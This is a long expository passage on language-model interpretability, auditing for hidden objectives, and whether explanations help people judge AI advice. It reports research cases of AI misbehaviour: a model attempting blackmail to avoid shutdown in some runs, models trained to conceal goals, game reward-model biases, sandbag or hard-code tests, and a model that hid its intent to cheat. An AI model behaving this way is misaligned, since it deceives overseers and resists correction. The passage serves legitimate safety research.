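Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tries to trace how one feature leads to another, which a list of features does not show. *Circuit Tracing* describes first building a replacement model, in which a more readable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for parts of the original. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses a small number of active features, but it learns to imitate what the original parts compute, so its features at one layer contribute to later layers.

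For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. They remove the weak links and group similar features, which leaves a diagram a person can read. Because the diagram describes the replacement model, not the original, they test it by suppressing or swapping the corresponding patterns in the original.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. In one prompt, they asked it for 36 + 59. People learn at school to add the units first (6 + 9 = 15), write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

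The trace showed that the model instead split the problem between two parallel routes. One route used approximate sizes. Its features responded to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route used only the last digits. One of its features responded when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

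When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. This explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it isn't faithful to how the model added the numbers. The model had probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, and had learned to add through training that rewarded the right next token, so nothing required its explanation to match its method.

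How a model adds matters to someone who wants to know when it will go wrong, though not to someone who only wants the sum. A person who uses the schoolbook method may forget to carry. A model that combines a rough size with an exact last digit would be more likely to get the last digit right and miss by exactly ten, so a user who checked only the last digit would be checking the part least likely to be wrong.

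In one case, the method also caught reasoning that was worse than unfaithful, because a reader would have taken it for an independent check of the user's answer. The user had given the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with an answer he said he had worked out himself. The trace showed the model working backwards from his answer to find steps that would lead to it.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their traces gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases the diagram is incomplete, because the replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly and the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attended to, although that choice may be the most interesting part. According to Anthropic's post on the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a prompt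 of a few dozen words takes a few hours of labour to analyse, and the savings assistant's system prompt alone could easily run to thousands of words.

### Descriptions in plain language

Some researchers use another language model to interpret activations. This model, called an activation oracle, is trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as what action the inspected model is considering. Its answers can express a whole idea, whereas a feature has only a label, but like other language models it can make things up.

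Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first describes an activation in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training aims to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original. This builds in a check on the descriptions, because a vague or irrelevant one would make the activation harder to rebuild. Training therefore pushes the first model towards informative descriptions.

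The check applies to the description as a whole, though. Suppose it reads "the assistant is comparing savings accounts, suspects a test, and believes the user is a nurse". If the first two parts are enough for a good reconstruction, the part about the nurse may be made up. The two models could also come to use a phrase with a meaning that only they share. An inspector should therefore treat each statement as a hypothesis and test the important ones by another method.

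Used with this caution, the descriptions can provide some evidence about whether models recognise tests. According to Noqta's (2026) summary of an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Even if some of these descriptions are invented, it is hard to see why invented ones would be so much more common in tests.

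### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues used a cheaper method in their Spanish experiment. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. To build it, they took 1,000 ordinary texts and calculated how a very small change in the activations at one layer would affect the activations at the final layer, at the same token and every later one. The average of these effects is a table of numbers, J. For any new activation a, the scores of all the words in the vocabulary are then

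scores = W × normalise(J × a)

where W is the model's own table for converting final activations into word scores, and "normalise" rescales the numbers. The inspector reads the top of the list. Averaging is important because it leaves out effects that are peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency to say the word.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was near the top of the lists from the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, swaps like this changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. An explainer published by Hugging Face reproduces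 a small example on an open model, so the method has also worked outside Anthropic.

The team also tried the lens on a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and that he intends to shut the model down the same day. Before the model had written anything, the lists included words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs.

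A tester who treated those runs as independent could apply the rule of 3 divided by n and conclude that the true rate was below 1.7%. But the researchers then removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The model's explicit remarks that it was in a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The removal may have disturbed the model in other ways, and in most runs it still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Still, the absence of blackmail in the original runs seems to have depended partly on the model's knowing that the situation was staged. Removing the patterns acted on something closer to the source of the model's remarks about being tested than the earlier experiment on editing written reasoning, which could only delete the remarks themselves.

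Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal every plan. It reads single tokens, so a motive without a short name may appear as a few disconnected words or not at all. The patterns it reads account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and a good deal of the model's processing happens in the rest. In one experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of even length. It broke the lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no number appeared in the lens's lists, and swapping the patterns that represent numbers did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

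The researchers suspect that a bad habit could become automatic in the same way. If the savings assistant is given a hidden instruction to favour a bank, it has to connect that instruction with the accounts in front of it, and the connection may well pass through readable words. If it learned to praise that bank over thousands of training conversations, it may not need to represent the word "sponsor", just as a fluent speaker doesn't need to think of the word "verb" to use one.

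### Blind tests with human teams

All these methods look better when the researcher knows what to look for. A fairer test is to hide a motive in a model and have people who don't know the motive try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and advice to drink bottled water. They trained it to satisfy these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. A user who asked for a banana bread recipe might get one with chocolate in it and notice nothing odd.

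Four teams then tried to discover the aim, some with black-box and some with white-box access. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the same behaviour in Astra when they could read only its reasoning.

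Three successes out of four are encouraging, but they do not show that reading activations was necessary. Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the sparse autoencoders in his game, because the data were easier to understand than the team had realised. An outside inspector may not have access to the training data, however, and so could not use this alternative.

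In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used their lens on the same model again. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's answers, even when it was asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The result is striking, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An inspector who did not know would have had to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words such as "AI", "chat" and "assistant".

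### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams are scarce, and they can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test that a program can repeat. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using two methods. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

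The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automatic audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
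| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without looking inside the model. In text completion, the investigator leaves out the usual chat format and lets the model continue raw text, which may bring out things it has learned not to say as an assistant. Without a helper, these three tools did no better than plain chat, partly because the investigator often forgot to use them or used them badly.

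The internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. When that training was stronger, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. Pushing the activations towards honesty hurt the investigator's results in every group, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which created false leads.

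Some tools had large effects that don't show up in the averages. In the easiest group, the investigator found a bias against regulating AI in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It found the bias in 15 runs with text completion and a helper. None of the internal tools helped it find another behaviour, giving only praise to people from Anthropic. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Transluce's study of how Claude treats famous safety researchers suggests that such behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks.

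Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was very close to the truth, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might well get more out of the same tools.

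Other features of the benchmark probably make it too easy. The researchers added each behaviour through short, narrow training, and behaviours added this way tend to leave clearer traces than faults that develop over months. The investigator also started with the information that there was something to find. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

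The plain-language descriptions did comparatively better in a different test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to investigators trying to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, in some runs without its training data. Noqta reports a success rate of 12–15% with the descriptions and under 3% with the tools used for comparison. The improvement suggests that internal tools can help where questioning reveals almost nothing, although the investigators still failed at least 85% of the time.

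### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of some kind. She audits it and finds nothing. If her method would find an existing behaviour with probability s, and never accuses an innocent model, the chance that the model has one anyway is

0.1 × (1 − s) / [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9]

| Method | s | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit |
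|---|---|---|
| Best tool in AuditBench, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average tool, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 8.0% |

Even the best tool only halves an auditor's doubt, and on the hardest models it barely reduces it. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because a tool tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Using chat alone, the investigator found one model's excessive concern for animal welfare in nearly every run and some other behaviours in almost none. The auditor also can't be sure that the 14 behaviours in the benchmark resemble the one she is worried about.

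Using more tools would reduce the doubt about whether a model has a hidden motive, particularly if the tools fail in different places, but at present it can't remove that doubt entirely. To show that a model has no hidden motive, an inspector would need a complete account of what its activations represent, and the best available methods leave most of that unexplained. When a developer reports that interpretability tools found no sign of deception, the result depends on the search as well as the model. It is weak evidence unless readers also know how often the same search finds deception that somebody has planted.

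A positive finding is much more useful, because she can check it without trusting the tool that produced it. If the lens shows "commission" while the savings assistant compares the two accounts, she can remove that pattern and count the recommendations again, look for the instruction in the system prompt, or switch which bank pays the commission and see whether the recommendation changes too. She loses an afternoon if the tool was wrong, but if it was right, she has found a cause that the customer could not have seen and that may never have appeared in the assistant's written reasoning.

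## Do people judge better when they are shown an explanation?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help its reader, who may skip it, misunderstand it, or take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the system is competent. Researchers therefore have to watch people use explanations to find out whether their judgement improves.

In a typical experiment, participants answer questions with advice from an AI, and the researchers know which pieces of advice are wrong. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation. The researchers count how often each group follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice.

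### More trust or better-placed trust

An invented example shows why both counts are necessary. An assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people follow | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers that people follow | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All answers that people follow | 72 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
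| Gap between the first two rates | 40 points | 15 points |

With explanations, people agree with the assistant 20 percentage points more often, and they would probably say in a survey that they trust it more. But they are worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The answers they follow are right 83% of the time (76 of 92), compared with 89% without explanations (64 of 72).

Their scores still improve. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves the right one, so people get 64 + 12 = 76 questions right without explanations and 76 + 4 = 80 with them. But they would also have scored 80 by following every answer. If the assistant had been right only 50 times, and people had followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, explanations would have lowered their score from 70 to 57.5. Explanations that only make people more likely to follow the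 AI can therefore look helpful when the AI is better at the task than the people using it.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to improve people's results, and found that the AI would have done better alone in every one. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its advice, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

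A fairer test uses an AI that is no better than its users, or one that is often wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) shows each participant four right answers and four wrong ones from a language model, so someone who accepts every answer is right only half the time. Some participants see only the answer, while others also see the chain of thought, a summary of it, or a separate argument that the answer is correct.

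Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't replace counting how often they follow its right and wrong recommendations. In Sunny (2025), *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, people judged loan applications with advice from two programs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. Only 15 people took part, divided among four kinds of explanation, so a few unusual participants could have produced the difference. The study doesn't report how often people followed right and wrong recommendations. Participants were more willing to accept the less accurate program when they could understand or challenge its reasoning, but that isn't evidence of better judgement.

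Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal study, would rather judge reliance by whether the user follows the AI when it is likely to do better than she would, not by whether each answer turned out to be right. Their example in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is an AI that gives the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so judging by outcome makes following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart. By Fok and Weld's standard, the people in the table who followed 16 wrong answers may have acted sensibly, if they would have got more than 20 wrong by themselves. But explanations are supposed to let people detect wrong answers, and people who follow every answer for this reason still cannot do that.

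### Explanations that raised agreement

Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known test with an AI about as accurate as the people using it. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening. In two tasks, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. The third used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot scored 67%. Participants in the review tasks earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

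Everyone who had the AI's help saw its advice and its confidence (its estimate of how likely it was to be right). Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words that either LIME or one of the researchers had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short argument based on the answers in a preparation book.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, which was also better than the AI scored alone. When they saw the highlights as well, they scored 88%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over confidence alone on the other tasks either.

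These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people learned to discount the book-review AI's advice because its mistakes were easy to spot.

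They also tried showing an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who learns that the AI may be wrong still has to work out the right answer.

### What it costs to check

One explanation for these results is that checking takes effort, and people do it only when it seems worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. Only one of each maze's four possible exits was reachable from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see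 the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the path. Solving a maze of that size takes a long time, but tracing a highlighted line is much quicker. The benefit disappeared when the researchers instead wrote out the same path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which was harder to check because people had to match each word to the maze.

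The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these lines accepted a wrong exit. That is too few people to show that the true rate is zero, but the result fits the pattern.

The stakes mattered too. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth making when

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

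In an experiment with 114 people by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong maze exits when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort at the higher rate and up to a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

The same calculation applies to the woman choosing between two savings accounts, where the wrong choice costs her $55. If she thinks there is a 40% chance the assistant recommended the worse account, a check is worth up to $22 to her. Comparing both banks' terms in a table takes a few minutes, so she has good reason to do it. Searching a long chain of thought for signs of a hidden sponsor could take an hour and might reveal nothing.

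Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made verification easier. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, two of them from the Bansal study, and in those three people and AI did just as well together without explanations.

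The evidence doesn't support such a clean split, because Fok and Weld drew it after the results were known, and verifiability is a matter of degree. But the split explains why similar-looking explanations can have different effects. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a reliable encyclopedia, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say that the film was terrible.

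The theory also shows what is wrong with the savings assistant's explanation. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits in which the task is to find the nearest. They predict that showing the path to one exit would not help much, but showing the shortest path to each of the three would. Similarly, the customer needs the full terms of both accounts, because account B's higher opening rate, the assistant's reason for recommending it, cannot show that B is better than A.

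On this view, verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. An AI could find the right exit by some strange process and then draw a path to it. The path would not be a faithful account of how the AI found the exit, but it would still prove the answer correct. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can be more useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model or predicting how it will do on new cases. An inspector has such a purpose when she wants to know whether the assistant would still recommend B if B were worse, which she cannot learn by verifying one recommendation.

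Some answers, such as a prediction that a defendant will offend again next year, cannot be checked when they are given, however clearly the program explains them. Users also need enough knowledge to recognise a good answer, so an explanation that lets an accountant verify a tax calculation may be useless to her client.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

In the maze experiments, the explanation of a wrong answer always contained a visible mistake. But language models can write a convincing argument for almost anything. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied what happens when somebody uses this ability to mislead people. Every one of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers told the language model which answer to defend and what style to use, then removed the explanations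 that seemed least trustworthy. After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

In about 65% of cases, people said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Over all the questions, trust was about 0.4 points higher for right answers, so people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. But this ability seems to have come mostly from knowing something about the subject, and little from reading the explanation.

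People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones on easy questions, where they rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right ones at 4.98. On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, against 4.76 for right answers) and in business, but in mathematics and logic they trusted them about a point less. This fits the verification account, since a reader can sometimes find the faulty step in a short proof but can't easily check a claim about a clinical trial.

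The most persuasive explanations for wrong answers cited studies or statistics in a neutral tone, much as an expert would. With one such combination, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. Flattery and sympathy were generally less persuasive, so a user who has learned to distrust them could still be misled by an assistant that sounds like an expert.

Fan and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the answers but did not measure how often they would have acted on them. They also had no group without explanations, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. Most of the analysis treated all 40 of a person's ratings as independent, which makes some differences between subjects and between groups of people look more certain than they are. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, more than an ordinary assistant would get wrong. Still, the result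 undermines the common hope that people will reject a wrong answer once they see the reasoning behind it.

A chain of thought could mislead readers in a similar way without anyone intending it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) plants flaws such as missing steps, contradictions and invented details in the reasoning that people read, and separately changes how confident it sounds. This design can distinguish readers who respond to the quality of the reasoning from those who respond to its tone. The paper reviews earlier research which found that readers often judge reasoning by whether it seems plausible. If Fok and Weld are right, a chain of thought should help someone recheck the steps of a mortgage calculation, but do little to help someone decide whether to accept a recommendation when the text leaves out its real cause.

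### Showing the evidence for each claim

Linking each claim in an answer to its source should make the answer easier to verify. *PaperTrail* (2026) matches the claims in a language model's answers about academic papers to evidence in those papers. Participants (26 people, judging by the reported statistics) used both this interface and an ordinary one. They reported significantly less trust in the language model when they could see which claims had support.

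They became more sceptical, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The paper suggests several possible reasons. Some people may have trusted the interface as a whole because it was so open about the evidence, even as they trusted the model less. The tool may also have made some users more trusting and others less, which would cancel out in the average. Several participants edited the model's answers very little under time pressure. The study was also so small that it could have missed a real change in behaviour.

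Less trust was probably an improvement if the answers contained unsupported claims, but a user gains nothing from noticing such a claim if she leaves it in her report. A citation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive if nobody opens it, as Fan and colleagues found. They propose that software check every citation and figure and label the ones it cannot confirm, though they did not test this.

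### Time, interface design and expertise

Better design might make people read explanations more carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the right ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they push people to think before they accept advice.

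| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| People followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The share of people who got the right answer despite bad advice more than tripled when they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, whether the advice was right or wrong, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right three times in four, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the advice was good. Forcing made people more sceptical of all advice, and only partly better at picking out the bad advice.

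The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the harm. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing significantly helped only people who said they enjoyed difficult thinking. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong.

Experts may also use explanations differently from people recruited online. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied professionals who search overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. Each person scored about twelve hours of recordings, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI. One version of the AI showed only its results, while the other also showed how confident it was and which signals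 had influenced it. The professionals used the AI either from the start or only afterwards, to check scores they had already made.

The transparent version worked best as a later check, with a median improvement of about 30% over the opaque version in detecting individual arousals. This fits the other experiments, because an expert who has already scored the recording can compare her answer with the AI's and examine where they differ. But only eight professionals took part, so the 30% is a very rough estimate. The transparent version also added several things at once, so it is unclear how much the explanation itself helped. In the Bansal study, the AI's confidence was useful without any further explanation. Kraft and colleagues found that people using the AI outperformed unaided experts, but they compared scores with the clinical standard used to train the AI, which tends to favor scores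 that agree with the AI's.

Experts did not always benefit most from explanations in the other medical studies that Kraft and colleagues review. In one, less experienced clinicians gained the most and experienced ones gained nothing significant. In another, radiologists were more accurate when the AI pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples, though they were mostly unaware that the format had influenced them. Clinicians may also say that they doubt an AI's advice and still follow it, so interviews can't replace a count of their decisions. According to reviews that the paper cites, researchers observe the intended users doing their real work in only about 5% of evaluations of explanations.

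Both the transparent version and the later check also slowed the sleep professionals down. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes, but most preferred to have the AI's help from the start, which was quicker. If a hospital let its staff choose, they might therefore pick the faster arrangement, even if the slower one caught more mistakes.

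## What can an ordinary user see or demand to be told?

The people in these experiments saw whatever explanation the researchers gave them, while customers see what the developer chooses to display. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer display the chain of thought itself. The law can sometimes force a company to give reasons, but mainly for decisions such as refusing a loan.

### What the products display

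According to OpenAI's guide for programmers who build on its models, the company does not expose the raw reasoning. Programmers can request a summary, though for the latest models OpenAI may first want to verify their organisation. The response also includes the number of reasoning tokens the model produced, because customers pay for them. A programmer might therefore learn that the model wrote 12,000 tokens before recommending account B, but not be able to read them.

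Anthropic has similar rules. *Thinking*, its documentation page on Claude's reasoning, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. By default, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models return no readable reasoning, only an encrypted copy of the full text. The customer's program sends this copy back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Several of the newer models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

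Customers used to see more of a model's reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in May 2025.

People who want to read a model's whole chain of thought can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. DeepSeek R1 showed its chain of thought in full when it came out in January 2025, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also produce theirs in full. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, wrote in August 2026 that these texts can be long and confusing, which he thought was probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

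The documentation describes the programmers' interface, and an app may show less. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that summaries had disappeared from Codex, the company's coding tool, on 9 July 2026, although programmers could still get them through the paid interface. If that is right, Codex users lost their view of the reasoning through a change to the product that didn't require changing the model.

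Users can usually also see some of what an assistant does with its tools, such as which web pages it opened. For the woman choosing a savings account, a link to each bank's terms is probably more useful than a summary of the assistant's reasoning.

### Why developers withhold the full text

The reason developers now emphasise most is copying. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation from chains of thought as one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

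OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) argues that reasoning is especially valuable to people copying a model because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. It also raises the safety concern that the copy may learn the original's skill at finding weaknesses in software without its habit of refusing to help attackers.

To test how much the reasoning adds, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work. Some students learned from the exact reasoning, and others from what customers normally see, including the summaries. After the first stage of training, the students with the exact reasoning generally did better. According to the Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after a further stage they stayed ahead only with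 the largest amount of computation tested, and with less computation the other students did better. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous skills. The results support that conclusion for copiers with plenty of computing power, but suggest that summaries can be nearly as useful to everyone else.

OpenAI has nevertheless made the reasoning much harder to extract. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a real attack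 in which operators got the model to reproduce its protected reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking any encryption.

A developer might consider showing each customer the reasoning behind a few answers that she disputes. A customer who wants to know why she got one piece of advice needs only one chain of thought, whereas someone training a copy of the model needs a great many. But copiers can open many accounts. OpenAI reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so even a small allowance for each account could add up to a useful training set. Checking the identity of anyone who asks would reduce this problem, but customers would give up some privacy.

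There are other reasons besides copying to hide the raw text. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises companies that build products on OpenAI's open-weight models not to show it to their users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal things the company did not intend to, such as the instructions it gave the model. The concern about revealing instructions is reasonable when they contain a password or another customer's details. But in the savings example, the customer needs to know about the instruction to favour account B, and following the advice would keep it from her.

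When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from customers. One reason it gave was that it wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation. That meant not training it on what is polite or acceptable to say, and the company did not want to show customers such unfiltered text. If millions of people read the reasoning, a company would be under pressure to train away whatever embarrassed it. A later OpenAI experiment gives reason to take this argument seriously, because a model penalised for revealing its intention to cheat went on cheating and stopped revealing it. Hiding the text from customers may therefore keep it more useful to inspectors, but customers benefit only if someone independent of the company gets to read it.

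### What a summary can lose

A model's reasoning may omit the real cause of an answer, and a summary can drop the cause even when the reasoning includes it. In the experiments with planted cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one. If a summary kept a hypothetical 60% of those mentions, a user would see the cue mentioned in 15% of the cases where the model had used it.

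| Of 100 answers that a cue changed | Number |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and summary both mention the cue | 15 |
| Chain of thought mentions it, summary leaves it out | 10 |
| Neither mentions it | 75 |

In 85 cases, the customer sees a summary that doesn't mention the cue. In 10 of these, the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning but the summary left it out. In the other 75, the model never mentioned it. The customer can't tell which cases are which. Only the developer can, by comparing the summary with the full reasoning.

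Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. That may well be true for a long calculation, where the key ideas are the main steps. But a hidden preference for a sponsor might appear in only one sentence out of several hundred, and a model writing a short summary could reasonably omit it as a detail. Developers could measure how often this happens by planting cues in prompts, selecting the chains of thought that mention them, and counting how many of the summaries also mention them. They could publish the rate without revealing customers' conversations or providing text that others could use to train imitation models.

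In a blog post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding reasoning from customers who run agents, because they pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what went wrong in a complicated task. He concedes that the chain of thought isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, and that without it a faulty process may run unnoticed until it has destroyed something. He offers no measurements, but OpenAI's monitorability tests suggest that a customer who sees only actions and answers has a much weaker check on an agent than OpenAI has.

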